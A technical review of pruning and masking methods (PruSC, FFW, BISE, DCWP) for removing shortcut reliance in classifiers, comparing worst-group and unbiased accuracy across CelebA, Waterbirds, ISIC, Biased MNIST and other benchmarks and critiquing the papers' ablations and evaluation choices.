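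Le and colleagues tested PruSC on CelebA, Waterbirds and ISIC, a set of skin lesion photographs labelled benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign lesions in ISIC have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. To test for this, Le and colleagues digitally added patches to images of malignant lesions.

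The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs. Group DRO trains a network to minimise the loss of its worst group and needs a group label for every training image. DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using a small set with groups of equal size. "DFR, cluster subset" uses PruSC's subset instead, so it needs no group labels.

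| Method | Uses group labels | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 49.7 | 34.4 | 63.3 |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.7 | 59.0 | 87.0 |
| DFR | yes | 88.3 | 77.7 | 85.6 |
| DFR, cluster subset | no | 67.7 | 48.8 | 74.6 |
| DCWP | no | 73.2 | 45.1 | 54.8 |
| PruSC | no | 89.7 | 75.1 | 79.8 |

The Waterbirds figures come from the revised paper. An earlier version gives 74.9% for standard training, 66.4% for DCWP and 82.5% for PruSC, so the gain from PruSC is 7.6 points in the earlier version and 16.5 in the revised one. DCWP is 8.5 points worse than standard training in both versions.

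The ISIC result is the most interesting of the three because no training image shows a malignant lesion with a patch. Resampling can't supply such images, and Group DRO and DFR needed artificial ones. PruSC had none and still correctly classified 75.1% of the test images in this group. The training set does contain benign lesions with and without patches, and the contrastive loss may have drawn their representations together until the patch had little effect on the prediction. Retraining the last layer on the same subset reached only 48.8%, so rebalancing at that layer doesn't account for the gain.

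In the rerun, DCWP scored about six points lower on CelebA than Park and colleagues reported. The rerun used a different split of the data and mined counterexamples with an early-stopped network instead of a GCE network. It is therefore a fair test of DCWP with a generic miner, but it may understate how well the method works when the miner suits the dataset. On ISIC, no miner could have found the missing group.

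A rerun with the smaller ResNet-18 breaks CelebA down by group:

| Method | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.5 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 50.2 |
| DCWP | 75.9 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 81.8 |
| PruSC | 90.5 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 91.2 |

DCWP raised accuracy on blond men by almost 32 points but lowered it on both non-blond groups. It seems to have made the network more likely to predict "blond", as expected if the mined errors were mostly examples with the rarer label. PruSC improved accuracy on both groups for which the shortcut fails and brought all four groups to within two points of one another.

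In exchange, it lost eight or nine points of accuracy on each of the two groups that follow the shortcut. Average test accuracy barely reflects this loss, because non-blond women make up 44% of the test images but only 2% of the training images. If the test set had the same mix as the training set, average accuracy would fall from about 98% to 90.5%.

### The balanced validation set in Waterbirds

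PruSC's weakest result relative to methods that use group labels is on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues suggest two reasons, the first of which affects many published results on this dataset. Researchers use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and half of its images (599 of 1,199) break the shortcut. A network that used only the background would score 50%. Choosing the version with the best average validation accuracy therefore favors networks that rely less on the shortcut, even without group labels.

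The advantage is larger for methods that train on the validation images. LaBonte and colleagues retrained only the last layer on half of the validation set, without any balancing. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds but 41.9% on CelebA, whose validation set is about as imbalanced as its official training set. Balancing the two classes raised these figures to 92.6% and 73.7%. When Le and colleagues retrained the last layer on a class-balanced subset of the Waterbirds training images, worst-group accuracy was only 74.6%. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the 18-point gap is a good reason to check which images each method used before comparing Waterbirds scores.

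Hill and colleagues avoid the problem by retraining on a held-out fifth of the Waterbirds training set instead of the validation set. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) describes the balanced validation set as leaking information about the test distribution. For a version of Waterbirds with a perfect correlation, it instead selects checkpoints on validation images in which every bird has its usual background.

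This explains part of DFR's lead over PruSC, since DFR retrains on held-out balanced images. It explains less of Group DRO's lead, because Group DRO, like PruSC, learns its weights from the training images, and any tuning on the validation set would also have helped PruSC. Le and colleagues' second reason is the size of the subset. A tenth of the Waterbirds training set is about 480 images, or 240 per class, chosen from 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds of many species. The mask may remove weights used to recognise species missing from the subset.

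### Six attributes and one mask

A group label describes only the attribute someone annotated, whereas clusters might reflect several at once. To test this, Le and colleagues trained a single PruSC mask on CelebA and evaluated it six times, each time forming four groups from hair colour and a different attribute. Group DRO and DFR used labels for gender only. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups for each attribute.

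| Attribute | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR | DCWP | PruSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 50.2 | 88.5 | 84.9 | 75.9 | 89.6 |
| No beard | 37.5 | 85.9 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 89.6 |
| Heavy makeup | 79.6 | 89.4 | 83.1 | 76.9 | 88.9 |
| Lipstick | 79.4 | 89.6 | 82.6 | 76.9 | 88.7 |
| Young | 87.5 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Pale skin | 83.5 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 88.7 |

PruSC improves on standard training for five of the six attributes and matches or beats Group DRO on most of them. But four of the six are nearly the same test, because blond people with beards are men, and non-blond people with lipstick or heavy makeup are mostly women. A method that removed only the gender shortcut would do well on all four, which is presumably why Group DRO does. The beard result also depends on only 64 blond people with beards in the test set, so each person accounts for 1.6 points of accuracy on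 that group.

PruSC does worse than standard training on age, which is more independent of gender. Accuracy on older people without blond hair fell from 90.9% to 81.4%. Le and colleagues instead emphasise accuracy on the smallest training group for each attribute, which PruSC improves for all six. But the labels on their printed training counts for age appear to be swapped. The group they track, young people without blond hair, is one of the two largest. In the actual smallest group, older blond people, accuracy rose only from 92.1% to 94.1%.

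The result for pale skin is better evidence, because accuracy in the worst group rose by five points without any label for pale skin. Overall, the experiment shows that PruSC can remove a shortcut nobody has annotated, but the evidence that one mask removes several unrelated shortcuts is weak.

### The mask without fine-tuning

Le and colleagues conclude that in a heavily biased network "there exists a smaller part of the network that learns the invariant features". Their ResNet-18 ablation on CelebA tests this claim more directly than their main results do. The first row below shows the unpruned network from their other ResNet-18 experiments.

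| Mask | Fine-tuning on the subset | Worst-group | Average | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 50.2 | 89.4 | 81.6 |
| with contrastive loss | none | 43.7 | 89.6 | 74.4 |
| none | whole network | 78.9 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| none | last layer only | 79.5 | 83.8 | 85.5 |
| without contrastive loss | surviving weights | 41.8 | 91.5 | 73.9 |
| with contrastive loss | surviving weights | 89.6 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
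| none | whole network, contrastive loss added | 67.4 | 88.8 | 81.6 |
| with contrastive loss | surviving weights, contrastive loss added | 67.7 | 83.7 | 80.4 |

The second row shows that PruSC did not find a subnetwork that resists the shortcut when the weights kept their trained values. If the trained network contained a finished subnetwork that ignored gender, switching off the other weights should have revealed it. Instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 50.2% to 43.7%, and unbiased accuracy fell by seven points. The search had favorable conditions, since its objective included cross-entropy, which rewards accurate classification, and it used the class-balanced subset with all the hard cases.

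Most of PruSC's 39.4-point improvement comes from fine-tuning. Training the whole network on the subset, with no mask, raised worst-group accuracy by 28.7 points to 78.9%. The mask adds the other 10.7 points. DCWP's mask also accounted for the smaller share of its gain.

The choice of mask still strongly affects the result of fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning reached 89.6% from a mask trained with the contrastive loss, but 41.8% from one trained without it, far below the result with no mask. An ordinary mask seems to discard weights that the network needs in order to recover, while PruSC's mask keeps them and probably removes some that interfere. The ablation therefore supports the claim that a biased network contains a subnetwork that a little further training can turn into a good classifier, which differs from the claim Le and colleagues make.

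Fine-tuning makes two to five passes through a tenth of the data, while the original training made 50 passes through all of it, so the network sees at most 1% as many images during fine-tuning. It is unlikely to learn to recognise hair from scratch in that time, and Le and colleagues could fairly reply that the useful features must already have been present. But retraining only the last layer, with every earlier weight intact, also reached 79.5%, so features can be present without a subnetwork that already uses them.

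PruSC's mask changes the representations that reach the last layer, but that layer's surviving weights still have values suited to the old ones. Retraining only the last layer, with the rest of the masked network frozen, would help show whether the low score of 43.7% reflects poor features or just this mismatch. If accuracy rose to about 90%, the subnetwork would contain the right features and lack only a last layer fitted to them.

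Le and colleagues also motivate pruning with a toy problem in which points form two interlocking crescents and horizontal position is almost enough to predict the class. A full network learned an almost straight boundary that relied on this shortcut. The same network, trained with a random half of its weights switched off, learned a more curved boundary. Because the masks were active while the weights were still changing, the example shows how pruning affects learning but gives little evidence about what an already trained network contains.

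The ablation covers only one dataset and one network, and the results may not carry over to others. For example, retraining the last layer on the cluster subset gave 79.5% with this ResNet-18 but 67.7% with the ResNet-50. The ablation also doesn't show that frozen masks must fail, since masks over BERT improved its scores on HANS without any change to the surviving weights. It would be particularly useful to repeat the ablation on ISIC, where no training image breaks the link between patches and benign lesions. If fine-tuning the whole network there fell well short of 75.1%, the mask would be providing a benefit that rebalancing can't.

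## Masks trained on balanced data with every weight left unchanged

PruSC's mask only helped after Le and colleagues fine-tuned the weights it kept. Nahon and colleagues' method, Finding Fantastic Weights (FFW), uses no fine-tuning. It freezes an ordinary biased network, trains a mask over it, and tests the remaining subnetwork. In the best case, this raises accuracy by more than 40 points. Unlike DCWP and PruSC, FFW needs a separate set of images in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated, with a bias label for every image.

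### A gate that starts fully open

FFW treats the network as an encoder followed by a classifier, which is the last layer. It masks only the encoder. Each encoder weight w has a trainable gate m, which can be any real number, and the network uses w × g in place of w:

g = 1 if m is above 0

g = 2σ(m/τ) if m is 0 or below

The sigmoid of 0 is one half, so doubling it gives 1 and the two pieces meet there. A gate at zero therefore leaves its weight intact, and the search starts from exactly the network that training produced. Without the doubling, every weight would start at half its value. (The paper's text starts the gates at 0 and its pseudocode starts them at 1, but either choice leaves the network unchanged at first.)

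When m is below zero, the gate multiplies the weight by a fraction between 0 and 1. Csordás and colleagues avoided such fractions with a hard threshold, while FFW removes them by lowering the temperature τ. It starts at τ = 1, trains the gates until validation performance stops improving, halves τ and repeats. A gate at m = −0.1 multiplies its weight by 0.95 at first, by 0.62 after three halvings and by 0.003 after six. The search ends when the network performs as it would at τ = 0, where every gate is fully open or fully closed.

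The gates have no random noise, and the loss has no sparsity penalty. A structured version applies the same gate to the output of a whole unit.

### An auxiliary head that predicts the shortcut

The gates are trained to minimise

task loss + γ × I(b, b̂)

where b is the bias label, b̂ is a prediction of it, and I is the mutual information between them, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The prediction comes from an auxiliary head, an extra layer with as many parameters as the classifier, attached to the encoder's output. Tartaglione (2022), in *Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced both the head and the penalty for training a network's weights. FFW uses them to train gates instead.

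The head and the gates have opposing objectives, so separate gradients update them. The head learns to predict the bias label with ordinary cross-entropy, and that gradient stops at the head because it would otherwise train the encoder to carry more information about the shortcut. The gradient of the mutual information passes back through the head to the gates but doesn't update the head, which could otherwise lower the penalty by becoming a bad predictor.

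For one batch of images, the mutual information is

I = sum over i and j of p(i, j) × log( p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j)) )

Here p(i, j) is the share of images whose true colour is i, multiplied by the average probability the head assigns to colour j on those images. Using probabilities instead of the head's top prediction makes the penalty differentiable.

Tartaglione points out that when there are two classes, a head that is always wrong still reveals the answer, so a simpler penalty that rewarded the gates for making the head wrong would not be enough. Suppose half the images are red and half are green. If the head gives the correct colour a probability of 0.9 every time, the mutual information is 0.37. If it gives the correct colour a probability of 0.1 every time, its cross-entropy is far higher, but the mutual information is still 0.37 because anyone could reverse its answers. The mutual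 information falls to zero if the head gives a probability of 0.5 for every image.

Nahon and colleagues treat the head's accuracy as an upper limit on the shortcut information that the classifier can use. De Moura Matos and colleagues, who keep the head in their successor method, show that their version of this bound holds if the head predicts the bias label perfectly, but acknowledge that perfect prediction "cannot be always ensured". A successful search makes the head inaccurate, so the bound is not guaranteed in the cases where it is needed. Training a new head on the finished subnetwork would be a stricter test than reporting the accuracy of the head trained alongside the mask.

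### When the label depends on the shortcut

Removing shortcut information can also do harm. If the task were to separate ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, a mask that removed colour would remove much of the answer. Nahon and colleagues model this with two quantities between 0 and 1. The network's biasedness, φ, is how far it relies on the shortcut feature, and the task's biasedness, K, is how far the task really depends on that feature. Giving up the feature causes an error of K(1 − φ). If ρ is the share of images that follow the shortcut, the probability of a correct answer in their model is

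ρ × (1 − K(1 − φ)) + (1 − ρ)(1 − φ)(1 − K)

A network that relies entirely on the shortcut (φ = 1) is right with probability ρ, and one that ignores it (φ = 0) is right with probability 1 − K. Removing the shortcut completely therefore improves accuracy only if K is smaller than 1 − ρ. If 90% of images follow the shortcut, K must be below 0.1.

The conclusion is sensible, but the model is only an illustration. The probabilities in the printed joint distribution add up to 1 only when φ and K are both 0 or both 1. Nahon and colleagues also don't estimate K for any benchmark, so their experiments don't test the theory.

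### Accuracy with one shortcut

The table shows accuracy on balanced test images. The auxiliary head column gives that head's accuracy on the full network, then on the subnetwork left by the weight mask. Chance accuracy is 50% for gender and 10% for the other shortcuts.

| Benchmark and correlation | Full network | Mask over weights | Mask over units | Auxiliary head | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
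| Biased MNIST, 99% | 88.46 | 97.79 | 97.63 | 98.45 → 15.74 | 46.50% |
| Biased MNIST, 99.5% | 74.23 | 97.30 | 96.68 | 99.75 → 17.14 | 44.62% |
| Biased MNIST, 99.7% | 46.04 | 89.36 | 92.46 | 99.96 → 27.84 | 36.47% |
| Biased MNIST, 99.9% | 10.02 | 22.29 | 19.91 | 100.0 → 23.13 | 43.11% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 80.42 | 87.08 | 86.95 | 72.22 → 50.00 | 49.11% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 95% | 43.03 | 61.48 | 60.97 | 79.22 → 10.47 | 5.32% |
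| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 98% | 29.92 | 58.80 | 59.20 | 82.18 → 10.85 | 3.19% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 99% | 23.90 | 58.25 | 57.92 | 85.27 → 9.77 | 2.73% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 99.5% | 20.50 | 51.57 | 52.02 | 89.67 → 10.03 | 6.93% |

On Biased MNIST, the mask works well until the correlation reaches 99.9%. A 60,000-image training set then contains only about 60 digits on an unusual background, compared with 180 at 99.7% and 600 at 99%. Nahon and colleagues suggest that with so few counterexamples the network never learned features of the digit separate from its colour. A mask could not supply such features, because it only selects among the weights that standard training produced. A network can still learn the digits from this data, since the best retraining method in their comparison, which uses bias labels, reached 94.0% at the same correlation.

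Making the network smaller doesn't explain the gains. At a 99% correlation, removing the smallest half of the weights left accuracy at 88.06%, and the head could predict the colour 99.04% of the time. FFW removed slightly fewer weights and reached 97.79% accuracy. But the share of weights removed is a poor measure of how many carried the shortcut. If gates start at zero, the threshold for keeping a weight, about half of the gates that hardly affect the loss might drift below it by chance.

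Structured masks, which remove whole units, come within about a point of the unstructured ones in most rows and do three points better at 99.7%. This is surprising because Nahon and colleagues expected that information about the shortcut might be spread too widely for structured pruning to remove it. So on these benchmarks, masking whole units, and not only single weights, can separate the shortcut from the label in trained networks.

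The gain on CelebA is smaller, and two retraining methods in the same comparison do better, at 90.9% and 91.4%. The head's drop to 50% is also hard to interpret, because the head may have been weak from the start. It predicted gender from the full, biased network with only 72.22% accuracy. *CutClean* (Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to recognise blond hair on a version of CelebA balanced for a private attribute, apparently gender, and a linear head still predicted that attribute with 87.59% accuracy. A network trained on biased data should carry at least as much of this information.

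On Corrupted CIFAR-10, removing very few weights produces large gains. Most of the removed weights are in the first few layers, which fits the idea that early filters detect the type of image damage as a simple pattern. In the first version of their paper, Nahon and colleagues reported that FFW beat every other method at all four correlations. The published version adds a comparison with uLA, a method that uses no group labels. FFW leads uLA by 17 points at a 99.5% correlation but trails it at the other three, including by 13 points at 95%.

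### Two shortcuts at once

In Multi-Color MNIST, the left background colour matches the digit in 99% of training images and the right one in 95%. This tests whether a method that removes one shortcut shifts the network's reliance to the other. Nahon and colleagues report accuracy for four groups of test images. The last row below averages the four groups, weighted by how often each would occur if the colour on each side were picked at random from ten.

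| Test images | Full network | After FFW |
|---|---|---|
| Both colours match the digit | 100.0 | 34.57 |
| Only the left colour matches | 97.7 | 35.17 |
| Only the right colour matches | 30.37 | 39.86 |
| Neither colour matches | 7.68 | 35.85 |
| Plain average of the four | 58.9 | 36.37 |
| Average with random colours | 18.7 | 36.1 |

The full network relies mainly on the left colour. After pruning, accuracy is nearly the same in every group, and the heads predict the left colour only 20.27% of the time and the right colour 16.55%. The mask seems to have removed most of the reliance on both shortcuts without replacing one with the other, but the pruned network misclassifies almost two thirds of the digits.

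Whether FFW improves accuracy depends on how the groups of images are weighted. The plain average falls by more than 22 points, but it gives a quarter of the weight to images on which both colours match, which would make up 1% of a test set with random colours. Images on which neither colour matches would make up 81%. FFW nearly doubles accuracy when the groups are weighted by these proportions, as they are for unbiased accuracy on the other ten-class benchmarks. The weighting also affects comparisons between methods. De Moura Matos and colleagues report a plain average of 60.3% for their successor method and note that it exceeds FFW's, but the successor would score about 19% with random colours.

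The shape of a digit determines its label without colour, so the theory about task dependence doesn't explain the low accuracy. A likelier reason is that the network had learned little about shape. If the two colours vary independently, both are wrong in only one training image in 2,000, which is even rarer than the counterexamples in Biased MNIST at 99.9%. The penalty may also have been too strong. Nahon and colleagues chose γ = 10 from tests on Biased MNIST, where raising γ to 200 cut accuracy from 97.79% to 23.31%, and then used γ = 10 everywhere.

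### Masks on partly trained networks

If a mask trained on balanced data could build a digit classifier out of any collection of weights, its success would be little evidence of what the original network had learned. Nahon and colleagues partly checked this by stopping the network's training at six points and searching for a mask at each. They used Biased MNIST with a 99% correlation, where one pass through the data takes 600 batches, and averaged the results over three runs.

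| Training before the search | Full network | After FFW | Head after FFW | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 batches | 9.65 | 9.71 | 9.98 | 50.34% |
| 100 batches | 10.06 | 11.16 | 10.03 | 51.41% |
| 300 batches | 9.97 | 10.30 | 10.02 | 50.86% |
| 1 pass | 9.96 | 12.42 | 13.48 | 51.19% |
| 10 passes | 16.68 | 46.39 | 23.81 | 48.26% |
| 40 passes | 89.34 | 97.96 | 15.81 | 42.01% |

After 10 batches, the head could already predict the background colour from the full network with 100% accuracy. The masks from the first pass removed this information, but the masked networks classified digits at close to chance. After 10 passes, the full network classified only 16.68% of the test digits correctly, while the masked one averaged 46.39%. The three masked runs differed greatly, with a standard deviation of 18.70 points. After 40 passes, the mask worked about as well as on the fully trained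 network.

The early failures are good evidence that the search depends on what training has put into the weights. The gates trained on the same balanced images at every stage, yet they found nothing useful in the first pass. The result after 10 passes suggests that a network can contain usable information about digits before its predictions reflect much of it.

The experiment gives less clear evidence of when information about shape appears in the encoder. FFW leaves the last layer frozen, and early in training this layer has learned to predict digits from colours. Even if some encoder weights had begun to respond to shape, the last layer might have been unable to use that information. Retraining the last layer after each search would show whether the encoder lacked the information or the last layer could not use it.

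The improvement between 10 and 40 passes could come from 30 more passes of learning or from a lower learning rate. De Moura Matos and colleagues report that the training recipe for this network cuts the learning rate to a tenth after 40 passes and again after 60, and such a cut often raises accuracy abruptly. It is unclear whether the last measurement came just before or just after the first cut. Searches after 20, 30 and 39 passes would settle this.

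### What the balanced set costs

For each Biased MNIST experiment, Nahon and colleagues build two sets of 60,000 images. The biased set trains the network. They divide the balanced one into 36,000 images for training the mask, 12,000 for deciding when to lower the temperature, and 12,000 for testing. About 32,400 of the 36,000 show a digit on a colour other than its usual one, which is 54 times as many as the biased set contains at a 99% correlation. (MNIST has only 70,000 digits, so the two sets must overlap heavily. The network has probably seen many of the test digits before in another colour, which may raise all the accuracies slightly.)

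The other searches used fewer balanced images, with 6,000 each for Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Multi-Color MNIST and 437 for CelebA. Finding a mask took between 22 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes on one A100 data-centre graphics processor, not including the time to train the original network.

Nahon and colleagues don't compare FFW with a network trained directly on the balanced set, or with the original network after retraining only its last layer on that set. The debiasing methods in their tables learned from biased data, so FFW's lead over some of them may come from the extra images. Without these comparisons, the results don't show that a mask is a good use of balanced data. On Biased MNIST, 36,000 balanced digits are probably enough to train an accurate classifier from scratch.

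Other work suggests that the simpler options would be competitive on CelebA too. Magliolo and colleagues trained networks on balanced data that recognised blond hair with 91.81% accuracy, almost five points above FFW, although they may have used many more than 437 images. Le and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18, the kind of network FFW prunes, on group-balanced data and reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. Their average over the four groups must be at least that high, so it was at most about two points below FFW's 87.08%. Both comparisons are rough because the data splits differ.

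The gap matters less for the claim that biased networks contain better subnetworks, because FFW never changes a weight and its masks fail on networks that have barely been trained. A direct comparison would still show how much of the available accuracy the frozen weights can reach.

Nahon and colleagues do not run the search without the penalty. On balanced images, colour doesn't help predict the digit, so the task loss alone does little to make the gates keep it. In their tests on Biased MNIST, the weakest penalty (γ = 2) gave the highest accuracy, 98.17%, although the head predicted the colour slightly more often than under stronger penalties, 21.49% of the time. De Moura Matos and colleagues tested their successor method without the penalty, giving rare groups more weight instead of using a balanced set. Accuracy was 96.0% without the penalty and 96.1% with it.

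A network can also classify well while encoding information about the shortcut. When Tartaglione trained networks on digits with random background colours, a head could still predict the colour better than chance. The private attribute could also be predicted from the accurate hair classifiers in *CutClean*. Accuracy depends on whether the last layer uses this information, and training on balanced data discourages that use without any penalty term.

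## Structured masks trained on the biased data with bias labels

FFW depends on its balanced set. When De Moura Matos and colleagues ran it instead on the biased training images of Biased MNIST, where the digit predicts the colour in 99% of images, unbiased accuracy fell from 88.9% to 80.6%. Two parts of its objective probably explain the drop. The ordinary loss rewards the mask for keeping colour, as in MRM. The penalty on colour information also does harm, because colour and digit are so closely correlated that the mask can't remove information about the colour without also removing information about the digit.

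Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE) uses the same biased images and reached 96.1%. It gives rare groups more weight in the loss, computes the penalty only on bias-conflicting images, and switches off whole units or filters instead of single weights. The remaining weights keep their trained values unless the user chooses to fine-tune them. BISE needs no balanced training set, but its main form needs a bias label for every training image.

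### Gates on units and filters

BISE multiplies the output of each unit or filter by

g = 1 if σ(m/τ) ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

where m is a trainable number that starts at zero and τ is a temperature. The condition holds exactly when m is zero or above, whatever the temperature. Every gate therefore starts open, and no gate ever passes a fraction of its unit's output.

The temperature matters only in the backward pass. If the straight-through gradient passes through the sigmoid, as the formula suggests, then at low τ the sigmoid is steep near m = 0 and almost flat elsewhere, so gates that have moved away from zero stop changing and the mask settles. BISE halves τ every ten passes through the data until it drops below 0.001. On Biased MNIST, stopping at τ = 0.01 gave the same accuracy and sparsity, which fits this explanation.

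The search trains very few parameters. De Moura Matos and colleagues use 240 gates for Biased MNIST, 300 for the small network used on Multi-Color MNIST, 3,840 for each ResNet-18, and 46,848 for a BERT with 109 million weights. BERT's gates are on its feed-forward layers and on the layer that summarises the text for the classifier. Its attention heads have no gates, so the search can't directly remove a shortcut there.

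### Weighting each group by the inverse of its size

Let C be the number of classes and ρ the share of bias-aligned images. BISE multiplies each image's cross-entropy by

1 / (Cρ) if the image is bias-aligned

(C − 1) / (C(1 − ρ)) if it is bias-conflicting

Two conditions determine these weights: the weights must average 1 over the training set, and they must all be equal if the data are already unbiased (ρ = 1/C).

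With ten classes and a 99% correlation, an aligned image has a weight of 1/9.9, or 0.101, and a conflicting one has a weight of 9/0.1, or 90, which is 891 times as large. Aligned images then make up 0.99 × 0.101 = 10% of the total weight and conflicting images 0.01 × 90 = 90%, the same proportions as in a balanced test set, so colour no longer helps to lower the loss. DCWP's factor of 80 is much smaller and would give the conflicting images about 45% of the weight here. The drawback of full balance is that 600 of the 60,000 training digits have 90% of the total weight. At a 99.9% correlation, it would be 60 digits, each with a weight of 900.

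On CelebA, each of the four groups gets a quarter of the total weight. The group counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) give a blond man a weight of 29.3, a blond woman 1.8, and a person without blond hair about 0.6. CivilComments, where the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a gender, sexuality, race or religion, needs less correction. Its largest weight is 5.3, for toxic comments that mention none of these.

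Group weighting often fails when used to train a whole network. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA, weighting each image by the inverse of its group's size. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%. The wide networks seem to have memorised the few blond men and used gender to predict hair colour for everyone else.

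A mask with 3,840 gates can memorise very little, which may be why group weighting works better here. But the frozen weights may already have memorised the rare images during standard training. In that case the full network has a low loss on them even with the weighting, so the loss does little to steer the search towards removing the shortcut. De Moura Matos and colleagues don't test either possibility.

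### Accuracy with and without fine-tuning

The table gives unbiased accuracy for every dataset except Multi-Color MNIST (plain average accuracy of its four groups) and CivilComments (worst-group accuracy). The last column repeats FFW's results for masks over units, which Nahon and colleagues trained on balanced images. Their original networks had somewhat different accuracies.

| Benchmark and correlation | Full network | BISE mask alone | BISE mask, then fine-tuning | FFW mask over units |
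|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST, 99% | 88.9 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 97.6 |
| Biased MNIST, 99.5% | 75.1 | 92.2 | 96.3 | 96.7 |
| Biased MNIST, 99.7% | 66.1 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 92.5 |
| Biased MNIST, 99.9% | 10.0 | 15.7 | 60.5 | 19.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 95% | 47.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 61.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 98% | 33.4 | 42.8 | 50.5 | 59.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 99% | 26.9 | 23.1 | 42.4 | 57.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 99.5% | 22.0 | 21.9 | 34.2 | 52.0 |
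| CelebA | 76.5 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 87.0 |
| Multi-Color MNIST | 58.2 | 60.3 | 70.6 | – |
| CivilComments | 59.6 | 80.4 | 81.0 | – |

On CelebA, BISE's mask alone adds 13 points and scores higher than FFW's, although it was not trained on a balanced set. FFW had only 437 balanced images there, while BISE could use all 1,387 images of blond men in the training data. On the ten-class benchmarks, FFW had thousands of balanced images, and its masks do better than BISE's.

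The mask-only results on Biased MNIST and CelebA are BISE's best evidence, since only the gates changed. The fine-tuned results are harder to credit to the mask. De Moura Matos and colleagues fine-tune the surviving weights for 50 passes through the biased data with the group-weighted loss, which on CelebA is as long as the original training. They don't fine-tune the full network in the same way for comparison, and in the ablations of DCWP and PruSC, doing so produced most of the gain. Fine-tuning can improve accuracy a lot by itself. On Biased MNIST at 99.9%, the mask leaves accuracy close to chance, and fine-tuning raises it by 45 points. But on CivilComments, fine-tuning used a learning rate a thousandth of the original one and changed almost nothing.

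De Moura Matos and colleagues describe the fine-tuned results as state of the art, but on Corrupted CIFAR-10 this holds only among the methods in their table. The table omits uLA, which needs no group labels and beat even FFW at three of the four correlations. DCWP, which uses no bias labels, comes within two points of fine-tuned BISE at every correlation.

### Where the mask alone fails

The BISE mask does no better than the full network on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at correlations of 99% and 99.5%. The standard deviation at 99% correlation is 11.4 points over three seeds, so some searches may have found a useful mask while others ruined the network. The masks removed 92% of the weights at 99% correlation and 78% at 99.5%.

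BISE can succeed only if the original network contains an unbiased subnetwork, a limitation that De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge. This probably doesn't explain the failure here, because FFW found masks over units that reached 57.9% and 52.0% in the same kind of network at the same correlations. A much better mask was almost certainly available, but the search on biased data missed it. Memorisation would explain this, since the original network trained for 200 passes on a set with only a few hundred counterexamples. A balanced set avoids the problem by supplying images that the network has not already fitted.

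Biased MNIST at 99.9% correlation is different, because FFW also fails there, even though it trains the mask on 36,000 balanced digits. De Moura Matos and colleagues suggest that no good subnetwork exists at that correlation, and the evidence supports them in this case.

### Two colours and an incomplete correction

They also acknowledge that masks alone perform poorly when several shortcuts interact. On Multi-Color MNIST, the mask raises the plain average by only two points, and most of the digits it gets right still have a matching colour.

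| Test images | Full network | BISE mask alone | BISE mask, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both colours match the digit | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Only the left colour matches | 97.2 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| Only the right colour matches | 30.3 | 44.5 | 71.1 |
| Neither colour matches | 5.2 | 7.7 | 13.7 |
| Average with random colours | 16.7 | 19.2 | 27.3 |

The group weights are probably part of the problem. For two colours, De Moura Matos and colleagues weight each image by the inverse of how often its combination of matches occurs. The weight is 1.06 if both colours match the digit, 20.2 if only the left one does, 105 if only the right one does, and 2,000 if neither does. This gives the four groups equal total weight, so each colour still matches the digit in half of the weighted data. If the colours were chosen at random from ten, each would match only a tenth of the time. The formula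 for a single shortcut corrects for this with a factor of C − 1, which the formula for two shortcuts omits.

Relying on colour is still a good strategy under these weights, and the fine-tuned network seems to have learned it. Its largest gain is on images where only the right-hand colour matches. With random colours it would score about 27%, compared with 36% for FFW. Giving the four groups 1%, 9%, 9% and 81% of the weight would be a fairer test of whether BISE can handle two shortcuts, though a handful of images would then dominate the loss. BISE has not been tested on benchmarks with more than two shortcuts.

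### Choosing the mask with a validation set

BISE produces a different mask after each pass, so the experimenter has to choose one. For Biased MNIST, CelebA and CivilComments, De Moura Matos and colleagues report both the mask with the best accuracy on an unbiased validation set and the mask from the last step, which can be selected without such a set. For Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Multi-Color MNIST, they report only the last mask.

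For images, using the last mask instead of the one chosen on the validation set makes little difference. On Biased MNIST, at correlations up to 99.7%, the last mask is between 0.4 and 2.5 points worse than the chosen one, and on CelebA it is slightly better (90.1% against 89.7%). On CivilComments, the chosen mask has a worst-group accuracy of 80.4% and the last one 67.9%, so about 60% of the 20.8-point gain over the full network depends on the validation set. The last mask removes 45.7% of the gated neurons and the chosen one 26.0%, so the search apparently kept pruning after it had found the best mask.

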